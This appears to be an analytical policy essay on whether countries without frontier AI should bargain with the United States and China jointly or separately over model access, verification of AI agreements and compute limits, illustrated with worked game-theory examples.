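# Joint or separate negotiation: how states without frontier AI can bargain with the leading AI powers

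## Who is bargaining, over what, and what each side hides

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments elsewhere want those systems for their hospitals, firms and armed forces, and have to negotiate for them. They also have a stake in how countries could check that others keep agreements about AI, and in whether countries should limit the computing power used for AI. A government can negotiate these matters alone or with others in the same position. Which works better depends partly on what each side knows about the other, and both sides have reasons to withhold information.

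### Two leading powers and everyone else

A leading power is a state whose companies or laboratories build the most capable AI systems. A non-leading state has no such systems of its own, and many writers call the stronger non-leading states "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two groups using the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to published estimates, no company headquartered in the paper's twenty jurisdictions had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train smaller general-purpose models there. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier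 developer.

AI resources are concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Of the compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) added since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves less than a fifth for the rest of the world. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the global stock at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from France, Canada and the United Kingdom. A later count, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes from South Korea's science ministry, lists 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea. Brookings also reports that the same five companies are expected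 to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The European Union's July 2026 tender for up to seven very large AI computing sites offers at most €10 billion of public funding.

The gap between the United States and China is much smaller in model quality than in hardware. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Several Chinese models close to the frontier are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A state that falls out with Washington can therefore turn to Chinese models, at least for ordinary uses.

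The leading powers need other countries too. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable for other countries, but also judges full self-sufficiency impossible for the United States and China.

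### Access, verification and compute limits

Most governments' first aim is access, meaning permission to use the best models, usually through a paid connection to the developer's servers, and permission to buy the chips that run them. *Capability club*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, puts guaranteed access to frontier models ahead of every other aim. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Leicht gave a more exact target of access "at least at parity with the US commercial market".

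The obvious thing these states can offer in return is customers. Public authorities in the European Union alone buy about €2 trillion of works, goods and services a year. But Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that a big market counts for less than it did with ordinary software. Another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, while another heavy user of a frontier model takes up chips that the developer could use to serve someone else. Developers are in no hurry to find new buyers, partly for this reason and partly because they worry about misuse and about distillation (training a cheaper rival model on a leading model's answers).

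It does need electricity and sites. Leicht proposes that non-leading states offer American companies cheap or guaranteed power for new data centres in exchange for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. Chatham House thinks energy may be these states' strongest source of leverage, and cites cheap fuel in the Gulf and the cold climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland, which cut the cost of cooling. Other states control parts of the chip supply chain. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj lists Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Critical minerals also belong on the list, since Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, covers them.

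It is less clear how much these assets help in a negotiation. ASML is about as strong a monopoly as a country could hope for, but guywj concedes that it has given the Netherlands almost no leverage over Washington, which can respond to pressure over chips with pressure over defence, finance or trade. A monopoly helps a country only if the country can withstand retaliation, which is one of the main reasons to bargain jointly.

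Verification is the second subject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines it as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes what this could involve: inspectors looking for undeclared chip clusters, cameras in data centres, checks of building plans for hidden rooms, satellite and infrared images, and records from suppliers of data-centre parts. A non-leading state can provide several of these, for example by letting inspectors onto its territory and making its own suppliers disclose their records. In return it will want to see what the inspectors learn about the leading powers, and to have its own secrets protected.

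The second wish is harder to meet. Many of the best technical tools did not yet exist when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. Their substitute was more physical access, which a host with something to protect would like to avoid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of remote monitoring with "zero-knowledge" cryptography, which can prove that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else about it.

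The third subject is limits on compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches a regime that combines compute thresholds for training runs with consolidation of hardware, restrictions on some research, and international verification. Non-leading states matter to such a regime because developers could move to any that stay outside it. These states can bring their own chips under the limits, refuse to host anyone evading them, and withhold chip-making equipment from violators.

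Middle powers differ widely in what they want from limits on AI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that most of them have an interest in jointly stopping any actor, including the superpowers, from building AI far beyond human ability. Yet ECFR finds that most, including Japan and India, are uninterested in joint regulation for now and care more about innovation. Middle powers can also bargain for a role in governing an agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the first seats on its governing council to the United States and China, and leaves room for states with "specific leverage over AI development".

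Bargaining over all three subjects involves votes and signatures, which both leading powers collect. The US-led Pax Silica has 24 signatories, and China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members in July 2026. Kazakhstan has signed up to both. According to Brookings, the US State Department has drafted a letter telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. If Washington sends it, states will have to give up the Chinese organization to be part of Pax Silica.

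### What each side keeps to itself

A non-leading state knows better than anyone how badly it would suffer without foreign AI, including which ministries have built their systems on a single supplier and how many months a switch would take. It has good reason to understate this dependence. It also knows how ready it is to turn to the rival power, and it is tempted to exaggerate this because a credible threat to buy Chinese AI should improve an American offer. A government may also resist inspections at home because it fears for trade secrets or military data, or because it doubts that its parliament would agree, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether these obstacles are real or just convenient excuses.

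A leading power hides how far ahead it is. The largest American developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data, according to Stanford HAI. Even less is known about China's hardware. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit). It reaches that figure by two separate methods but gives it as reliable only to within a factor of ten. Much of the doubt comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. A Federal Reserve chart (2026) presents its Chinese data as a lower bound. A ministry in a smaller country is unlikely to produce a better estimate than American analysts, who have a strong incentive to get it right.

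Second, a leading power knows how willing it is to cut others off. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and foreign users had no say. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) formally models this worry. State A may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that others could not resist it. Only State A knows whether it would then override State B's sovereignty, so State B must guess when deciding what to do beforehand.

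The third secret is the terms that other states received. A leading power knows the terms of every deal it has made, but each partner knows only its own terms and whatever the others choose to publish. A government that is told "nobody else got more than this" often has no way to check.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

Economists and political scientists have a small set of terms for situations like these.

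- An *outside option* is what a party can get if it walks away. A ministry that can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers has a better one than a ministry whose software works with only one American supplier.
- A *compliance cost* is what a state loses by keeping its side of an agreement, and so the least it must receive to accept. Inspections of a data centre that holds military files cost the host more than inspections of one that serves a university.
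- *Private information* is something relevant to the bargain that one party knows and another does not, such as whether the military files are there.
- *Screening* means making an offer that only some kinds of counterpart will accept, at the risk of no deal with the rest. A small quota of chips in return for inspections would attract only the states with little to protect.
- An *information rent* is the extra gain a party keeps because the other side does not know how little it would have accepted. A state that would have admitted inspectors for 10,000 chips, and gets 30,000, has a rent of 20,000.
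- A *side payment* is a transfer of money, chips, security or market access that makes an agreement acceptable, for instance cloud credits for a country that has to close a computing site under a compute limit.
- A *commitment* is a promise that its maker would find costly or impossible to break. Under Leicht's data-centre contracts, a company that cut off its host would be left with an expensive building and no power.

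Suppose, hypothetically, that inspection rights in some country are worth 50,000 chips to a leading power. Compliance would cost the country either 10,000 or 30,000 chips, and only the country knows which. If the leading power offers 30,000, the country is sure to accept, and the leading power gains 20,000. If it offers 10,000, it gains 40,000 when the country accepts, but a high-cost country will refuse. The two offers are equally good on average if high and low costs are equally likely. If the leading power thinks low costs are more likely, it does better on average by making the low offer. The country will then sometimes refuse, even though a higher offer could have benefited both sides.

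No one in this example has made a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off, between asking for more and risking a refusal, as the essential reason hidden information makes bargaining fail. It cites a 1983 proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no procedure can guarantee efficient trade when buyer and seller each keep their valuation private. The example also shows why a country's claims about its own costs are hard to trust in these negotiations, because a country with low costs gains 20,000 chips if it can pass for one with high costs.

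### Three ways to negotiate, and how to compare them

A non-leading state can join a bloc whose members bargain as one party and accept or refuse offers together. Chatham House calls this pathway "share" and thinks it works best where states face common threats, trust one another and can enforce discipline. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers partnerships built on complementary strengths. Guywj admits the constant risk that the United States will break up the bloc by dealing with its members one at a time.

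A state can instead negotiate its own deal with one leading power. The United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to obtain advanced American models and a very large data-centre project. Chatham House regards this as alignment from a position of strength, but warns that a junior partner has few options if the senior partner changes its mind.

The third strategy combines joint and separate negotiation. Members might jointly negotiate a minimum, such as common inspection rules and a guarantee against sudden cut-offs, while each state remains free to trade its own energy or minerals for something extra. The coalition that Brookings proposes is partly of this kind, since members could still work with American or Chinese firms as long as they did not undermine the coalition's security. Two other pathways in the Chatham House paper are compatible with any of the three strategies.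 Buying from several suppliers improves a state's outside option, and specialising in one part of the supply chain gives it more to sell.

No single body of evidence settles which strategy is best. Formal theory can show exactly when a bloc gains or loses under given assumptions about who knows what, but not whether governments fit those assumptions. In laboratory experiments, researchers control what each player knows, so they can test whether secrecy itself caused a breakdown, although the stakes are small and the players are not foreign ministries. Arms control offers cases with real states, secrets and inspectors, but there are few of them, and chips differ from uranium. Trade and investment talks are far more numerous. However, states choose whether to join a coalition, so a difference in results may reflect who joined rather than what the coalition achieved. The AI deals of 2025 and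 2026 are closest to the question, but many of their terms are unpublished and most of their promises have not yet been seriously tested.

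## When joint bargaining pays if every position is known

Bargaining theory is simplest when each party knows what an agreement is worth to the others and what they would do without one. Governments never negotiate under these conditions, but the simple case isolates what a bloc gains or loses from its structure alone. It is also enough to refute the common view that states are always stronger together.

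### How two parties split a gain

The standard tool is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party's gain from an agreement is what the agreement would give it minus its outside option. The Nash solution is the agreement that makes the product of the two parties' gains largest. If the parties can pay each other in money and are equally willing to risk failure, each gets its outside option plus half of the total gain.

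Suppose a deal is worth 14. Without it, the state could get 4 from Chinese models and the leading power would get nothing. If they split the remaining 10 equally, the state ends up with 9 and the leading power with 5. If the state's outside option rose from 4 to 6, its payoff would rise only from 9 to 10.

Nash derived this rule from a few principles, such as that the parties waste no possible gain and that identical parties get identical shares. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had reached the same answer more intuitively in 1930, and Chae and Heidhues build on his approach in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*. In this approach, there is a maximum risk of breakdown that each side would accept to insist on its own terms instead of taking the other side's. The side with the lower maximum concedes something, and this repeats until the two positions meet. A government that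 greatly fears a breakdown therefore gets less than half.

### Substitutes and complements

A leading power usually deals with several states, so the damage from one refusal depends on what the others supply. Two states are substitutes for the leading power if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

Suppose the participation of either state alone is worth 10 to the leading power, and the participation of both is worth 14. The states lose nothing by taking part, and the two sides split the gain equally in every negotiation. In separate talks, each state has to assume that the other will sign. Its own signature then adds only 4, of which it gets 2, so the two states get 4 in total. If they bargain as a bloc, they can withhold all 14, so they get 7 in total.

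Now suppose one state alone is worth 4, and both together are still worth 14. Each signature adds 10 once the other state has signed. Separate talks therefore give each state 5, or 10 in total, while a bloc still gets 7.

More generally, if either state alone is worth *a* and both together are worth *V*, the states get *V* − *a* in total from separate talks and *V*/2 as a bloc. The bloc is better whenever *a* is more than half of *V*, that is, whenever the states are substitutes. A leading power that can replace one state with the other can play them against each other, and a bloc prevents this. Complements do better separately, because each can spoil most of the deal by itself and demand something in return for not doing so, whereas a bloc can make that threat only once.

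*Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that bargains with two groups of workers. The groups form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements. Pilots and cabin crew, for example, are complements because an airline cannot replace its pilots with more cabin crew. Something similar has happened in Germany, where pilots, hospital doctors and train drivers have all fought for the right to negotiate separately.

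The calculation above follows *Revisting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (Ide 2024), which studies suppliers selling through one retailer. Each supplier and the retailer reach a Nash bargain on the assumption that all the other pairs will agree too. That assumption becomes doubtful when complements are strong. If three states were each indispensable to a project worth 14, each would expect 7, and the leading power would have to pay out 21. Ide therefore checks the main result with the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries* (Inderst and Wey 2003) also uses the Shapley value, and there too the case for merging suppliers depends on whether their products are substitutes or complements.

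The table gives the two states' total payoff under both methods when their joint participation is worth 14.

| Value of one state alone | Separate talks, Nash | Separate talks, Shapley | Bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.7 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 0 | 14 | 9.3 | 7 |

The ranking is the same under both, but the stakes are smaller with the Shapley value. The ranking doesn't depend on an equal split either, because if the leading power kept 80% of every gain, the payoffs from separate and joint talks would shrink in the same proportion. A bloc could change the ranking only by bargaining more skilfully than its members do alone, for instance by pooling experts from small ministries. In the example where one state is worth 4, the bloc would need to win about 71% of the gain, instead of half, to match separate talks.

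Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, dispute the case for joint bargaining even among substitutes. In Horn and Wolinsky's model, the firm chooses how many people to employ before it negotiates pay. Upmann and Müller let the two sides bargain over pay and jobs together, and find that a joint union always leaves at least one group of workers worse off. The stronger group loses some of its bargaining power when it merges with a weaker one. The joint union also moderates its demands for each group, because any gain for one leaves less for the other. But the firm in this model needs some of each kind of labour to produce anything, so both groups have a veto, which most states with a data-centre site to offer do not have.

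### Which AI assets are substitutes

Data-centre sites look like the clearest case of substitutes, provided the developer does not need all of them. A developer that can build in the Gulf then has less need of Sweden or Finland, so competing hosts should gain by agreeing on common terms. But if demand for computing power is so high that the developer would build in every country on offer, each site adds its full value whatever the other hosts do. This is the middle row of the table, where a bloc makes no difference.

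A leading power can get around this by creating scarcity. Abreu and Manea (2024), in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, show that a seller who could serve every buyer may gain by committing to leave one out, and that it does best by leaving open which one. The result also applies to a buyer facing several sellers. An American developer that could use five sites might therefore announce that it will build only four, to make the five hosts compete. A host that expects this has a reason to join a bloc even when demand is high.

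The inputs to advanced chips are closer to complements. Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chip-making equipment and Taiwanese factories are worth little without one another, so by the simple rule their owners should negotiate separately. But that rule leaves out Washington's ability to retaliate in other areas, which worsens a state's outside option in the Nash solution. Suppose, as in the earlier example of complements, that each signature adds 10, but that a state which refuses now suffers damage of 6 at no cost to the leading power. An agreement then gains the two sides 16, the original 10 plus the avoided damage. The state's half is 8, but it starts 6 behind, so it ends up with 2. Two states negotiating separately therefore get 4 in total instead of 10.

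A bloc is not always the better choice. If the leading power can do the same damage to both members, 12 in all, the bloc gets 1. If it can do only 4 to the pair, perhaps because losing two allies at once would hurt it too much, the bloc gets 5 and is the better choice. The case for a bloc of chokepoint states therefore depends on whether retaliating against several allies is much harder than retaliating against one, which has to be judged separately for trade, finance and defence.

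Whether two states are substitutes also depends on what else the leading power has. Ide gives the example of American health insurers, whose customers value having many hospitals to choose from. Customers may accept a network that is missing one hospital but leave if it is missing two. An insurer can then do without either of two hospitals, but not both, so the hospitals are substitutes even though they treat different patients in different towns. Ide cites an estimate by Lewis and Pflum that independent hospitals raised their prices by 17% after joining a system based elsewhere. Greater bargaining skill could also explain the rise.

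A treaty on compute limits could work in the same way. Suppose it could survive with one country outside it but not two. On the Nash calculation, the last two countries to sign would get nothing if they negotiated separately, but half the treaty's value if they negotiated as a pair. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives the general condition under the Shapley value: two players gain by joining forces when the presence of other players makes them less complementary, and lose when it makes them more complementary. A government therefore has to look at all the leading power's suppliers and partners before it chooses allies.

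### The joint-bargaining paradox

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi pointed out that forming a bloc can hurt its members even when all parties are equally strong. Suppose a compute treaty needs the consent of the United States, China and three smaller states, and nobody gains anything without it. If all five bargain separately and care equally about the result, the Nash solution gives each a fifth of the gains, so the three smaller states get 60% in total. If those three negotiate as a bloc, they count as one of three parties and get only a third between them.

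With *n* equal parties, the Nash solution maximises the product of their *n* shares, so each party gets 1/*n*. If *k* of them merge, the product has *n* − *k* + 1 factors, and the bloc gets 1/(*n* − *k* + 1) instead of *k*/*n*. Cross-multiplying shows that the bloc gets less than its members would separately whenever (*k* − 1)(*n* − *k*) is positive, which is true if more than one party merges but not all do. This is an extreme case of complements, since every party has a veto and merging replaces the members' *k* vetoes with one.

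The paradox depends on treating the bloc as a single person. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, traces it to the loss of chances to make proposals. In this model, members first agree on a proposal within their coalition. A random draw then decides which coalition's proposal goes to the others, and larger coalitions are more likely to win the draw. In a three-player example, two players expect about 1.135 each if they bargain alone and 1.125 if they merge and share a single chance to propose. If they merge but keep a chance for each member, they expect 1.167 and the paradox disappears. A bloc entering AI talks would therefore do well to insist that each member can still make proposals.

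States can also share the proceeds without merging their negotiators. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* considers two risk-averse players who face a risk-neutral one. The two get half the money in total if they negotiate separately, and a third if they negotiate as one. If they negotiate separately but first sign a binding contract on how to divide their winnings, they can get two-thirds. The contract can be written so that one of them gains little from a mediocre offer, which makes that player a tougher negotiator. For states, this would mean signing a side-payment agreement before the talks, and the AI powers would have to believe that the states could not undo it.

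In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues confirm that a coalition loses when everyone's consent is essential, but show that it can gain in other settings. Their work on parallel bargaining describes one such setting, where two cable-television operators in different cities each negotiate with a different broadcaster. If the operators merge, a breakdown in one city still leaves them the income from the other, which makes them bolder. They also share the loss if a negotiation fails. Both effects depend on the operators' attitudes to risk.

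States could benefit in this way if one was negotiating with an American developer and another with a Chinese one. They would benefit less if both were negotiating with American developers and the US government controlled access to all American models, because one dispute could then end both sets of talks.

A bloc may also have a joint outside option, such as a shared model of its own. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, treat this option as a minimum for what the bloc must receive, rather than subtracting it before the parties split the gain. Suppose three equal parties have 12 to divide, so that each gets 4. If two of them could make 6 together without the third, nothing changes, because they already get 8 between them. If they could make 10, they must receive at least 10. On this account, a joint AI project would improve the terms its members get from a leading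 power only if it were better than the deal they could expect anyway.

### How a bloc approves a deal

Blocs also need a rule for accepting offers. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that divide a fixed gain, each with its own threshold for ratifying a deal. A group's share of the gain rises with the proportion of its members who must approve, and does not depend on the group's size. A higher threshold also makes the division within the group more equal.

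When states bargain as a bloc, the other side needs to satisfy only enough members to pass the deal. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates this with a treaty between Canada and the United States. Under simple majority rule, Canada could offer something to the senators of 26 American states and ignore the other 24. Under the US Senate's two-thirds rule, it must satisfy the senators of 34 states. A leading AI power bargaining with a bloc of ten non-leading states would have to satisfy six of them under majority rule and seven under a two-thirds rule.

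Delegation has the opposite effect, because members outside the negotiating committee know they cannot shape the offer and settle for less, which lowers the group's total. The University of Utah cites the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico, in which Texas gained water from the Rio Grande while Mexico received more of the Colorado River, at California's expense. The Senate committee that handled much of the negotiation had a Texan chairman, but the need for 64 of 96 Senate votes limited how far Mexico could favour one American state over another. A bloc that leaves its AI talks to its two or three largest members runs the same risk.

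### Divide-and-conquer offers

The analysis so far assumes that the bloc holds together. But a leading power may do better by breaking it with a divide-and-conquer offer, which gives a few members good terms and leaves the rest too weak to refuse bad ones.

Suppose three states each gain 6 if their bloc holds, and a loyal member gets 0 if the bloc breaks. If the bloc needs all three, the leading power can bribe one of them with slightly more than 6. That state leaves, the bloc collapses, and the other two gain nothing by holding out. If the bloc can survive one defection, a single bribe achieves nothing because the remaining two still get 6 each. The leading power then has to bribe two states, offering slightly more than 12 in total.

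In general, a bloc of *n* members that needs *m* of them to function breaks when *n* − *m* + 1 leave. If each member gains *g* from the bloc, bribing that many to leave costs (*n* − *m* + 1) × *g*. When the members' gains come entirely at the leading power's expense, breaking the bloc saves it *n* × *g*, which leaves a profit of (*m* − 1) × *g*. In the example, the profit is 12 if the bloc needs all three members and 6 if it needs two. The bribery is profitable whenever the bloc needs more than one member to function.

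A bloc is safer if some of its benefits come from a source other than the leading power. If half of each member's 6 came from a computing centre that the three states shared, breaking the bloc would save the leading power only 9. It would still gain by paying one bribe of 6, but not by paying two, which would cost 12.

When members gain unequally from bargaining jointly, the leading power will start by trying to buy off the one with least to lose. If three members gain 10, 6 and 2, and the bloc needs all of them, the leading power can break it by offering the third member 2. If side payments brought each member's gain to 6, the leading power would have to offer 6. The other members may therefore benefit from paying more to the one that gains least, even if it contributes little.

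Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, apply the same arithmetic to a monopolist with 100 customers. A rival needs 15 customers to survive, so the monopolist can keep it out by signing exclusive contracts with 86, leaving the rival only 14. They also show that the monopolist may have to pay customers almost nothing, because a customer who expects the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, and so loses nothing by signing too. In the three-state example, the leading power pays the bribes of 6 and 12 when members trust one another, but a government that was sure its partners were about to leave would accept almost any offer.

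A new AI developer outside the United States and China would face this problem if it needed customers in many countries to pay for training. The US State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica could likewise keep a rival grouping too small to work. But in *Naked Exclusion*, their reply to critics, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stress that exclusive contracts are normally too expensive to be profitable and work only under limited conditions, including a large minimum size for rivals. A bloc that can function with few members is therefore a much less attractive target.

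Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, puts such cases into one model, in which a single party makes offers to many others and each deal affects those who have not signed. That party keeps the total gain minus what the others could get by refusing, so it wants deals that make refusal worse, even if they reduce the total. If it can make each offer depend on everyone's replies, it can threaten anyone who refuses with the worst available treatment, and so arrange an efficient outcome while keeping most of the benefit. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, works out the best order in which to approach the others for a wide class of these problems. The party making the offers ranks the others and gives the first an offer worth accepting whatever the rest do. Each acceptance then makes the next easier to obtain.

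Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when the targets can see each other's offers. They also find that such offers can fail when made privately, if a surprising offer does not change what its recipient believes about the offers made to the others.

### What holds members to a bloc

The simplest protection is a penalty for leaving. If each member forfeits a deposit *p* when it defects, the leading power has to pay it *g* + *p*, where *g* is what membership is worth. In the three-state example, breaking the bloc saves the leading power 18. If the bloc needs all three members, it is safe only when bribing one costs more than 18, which requires a deposit above 12, or twice what membership is worth. If the bloc can survive one defection, the leading power has to bribe two members, so a deposit of just over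 3 is enough. Designing a bloc to work without some of its members is therefore a good substitute for harsh penalties, which governments would be reluctant to accept.

This is compatible with Sethi and Yoo's case for high ratification thresholds, because the number of members who must approve an offer can be set separately from the number the bloc needs to keep going. A bloc could require everyone's approval for a deal and still continue if one member left.

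Members could also insist that any offer to one of them go to all. A bribe of 6 to one state would then cost 18, which would wipe out the saving. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) shows that the effect of a ban on unequal offers depends on whether a party becomes more or less eager to sign when others do. In a fragile bloc each member becomes more eager, so equal but poor offers can still succeed if everyone expects the rest to give in. Members therefore also need to talk to each other. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested this on human subjects.

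States that negotiate separately have a commitment problem too, even when the leading power treats them all alike. *Collective hold-up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2023) studies a large party that needs the support of *q* out of *n* smaller parties and meets them one at a time. Everyone benefits once it has enough support. If the smaller parties have all the bargaining power, the last one needed can demand the large party's entire gain. Knowing this, the large party won't pay for earlier support, so the smaller parties all wait, hoping to be last. When the large party has far more at stake than they do, the delay can destroy so much value that the smaller parties would be better off with no bargaining power.

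This weakens the advice that complements should negotiate separately. The high payoffs in the lower rows of the table assume that every state signs at once, but states that each hold a veto over a compute treaty have a strong incentive to let others sign first. Iaryczower and Oliveros also find that stricter supermajority requirements increase the waste. They argue that if the smaller parties committed to limit what the last one can demand, the larger party would be willing to pay the earlier ones, which would reduce the delay. Non-leading states could do this without forming a full bloc by agreeing on a maximum price for a signature and negotiating the rest of their deals alone.

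## How private costs and outside options change the choice

The results so far depend on every government knowing what the others would accept. If costs and outside options are secret, a leading power can't offer a state exactly the least that state would accept. It has to guess, and some deals that would benefit both sides fail. Negotiating as a bloc can then help or hurt the members, because it changes which offer is best for the leading power.

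### Why deals that would benefit both sides fail

War is the standard example, because it leaves less for the two sides to share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. War would cost each state $20 and give it an even chance of taking everything, so war is worth $30 to each. Both should therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon argues that they might still fight because each has a reason to lie about what it would accept. Without that reason, they could resolve their ignorance by telling each other.

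In Fearon's model, one state chooses how much of what is in dispute to take, and the other gives way or fights. If the first state does not know how much the second wants to avoid war, taking more brings a larger gain but a greater risk of war. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off. Unless the first state greatly fears war, its best choice carries some risk of one. Letting the second state announce its position beforehand would not help. It would say whatever led the first state to take the least, so the first state would ignore it. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

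An announcement is believable only if making it would do a bluffer too much harm. A government that claims it could manage without American AI might prove this by moving a large ministry to a Chinese model, which a dependent government would find very hard to do. Fearon's other main cause of war is the difficulty of committing to an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both causes to AI and considers the commitment problem more dangerous.

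Better negotiating procedures cannot always solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), mentioned earlier, considers a buyer and a seller whose secret valuations could lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so nobody knows in advance whether a sale is worthwhile. It proves that no procedure can then guarantee every worthwhile sale unless someone forces the parties to take part or an outsider subsidises them. Both parties need information rents to reveal their valuations honestly, and these rents add up to more than the sale is worth.

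If the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure without a subsidy produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile sales then fail, but these are the sales with the smallest gains, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

The theorem does not apply to every bargain. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale. Similarly, if inspections are certain to be worth more to a leading power than they cost the host, a generous fixed payment always secures a deal. Bargaining then fails only because the leading power tries to pay less.

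Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, study two parties who both know that a deal is better than none but don't know how good the other's outside option is. If they can pay each other freely and any combination of outside options is possible, a procedure that always produces a deal must give each party the same expected payoff whatever its outside option. Under the Nash solution, a state whose outside option rose from 4 to 6 gained 1. If the improvement is secret, the state can profit from it only under a procedure that sometimes ends without a deal.

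### Two states with hidden costs

Suppose a leading power wants inspection rights in two states. Compliance costs each state either 1 or 3, as in the earlier inspection example but with chips now counted in units of 10,000. Both costs are equally likely, the two states' costs are independent, and each state knows only its own. Each acceptance is worth 4 to the leading power whatever the other state does, so the states are neither substitutes nor complements. The leading power makes a single final offer.

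In separate talks, an offer of 3 always succeeds and leaves the leading power with 1. An offer of 1 succeeds half the time and leaves it with 3 when it does, for an average of 1.5. The leading power therefore offers each state 1. High-cost states refuse and low-cost states just cover their costs, so the states gain nothing. Half of the deals fail, although all would have been worthwhile.

Suppose the states form a *compensating bloc*, whose members tell each other their true costs and divide any payment so that nobody loses. Their total cost is 2 a quarter of the time, 4 half the time and 6 a quarter of the time. The leading power would gain 1.5 on average by offering 2, 3 by offering 4, and 2 by offering 6. It therefore offers 4, and the bloc accepts with probability 3/4. The members have a surplus of 2 to share when both have low costs, which happens a quarter of the time, so together they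 gain 0.5 on average.

Finally, suppose they form a *veto bloc*, in which both members get the same payment and either can refuse for both. An offer of 1 each now succeeds only if both have low costs, so the leading power would gain 1.5 on average. An offer of 3 each always succeeds and leaves the leading power with 2. It therefore offers 3 each, and every low-cost state gains 2. The bloc as a whole gains 2 on average.

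The veto works by making a low offer riskier. A low-cost state that negotiates alone cannot convince anyone that its cost is 3, but if it is tied to a partner whose cost may really be 3, it receives as much as it would if its own cost were 3.

These results depend heavily on how much the leading power wants the deal. The table shows the two states' total average gain, depending on how much the leading power values each state's acceptance.

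| Value of each acceptance | Separate talks | Compensating bloc | Veto bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The veto bloc does better than separate talks only if an acceptance is worth between about 3.67 and 5 to the leading power. Above 5, the leading power offers 3 even in separate talks. Between 5 and 6, a compensating bloc does worse than separate talks, because the leading power still hopes to get both states for a total of 4.

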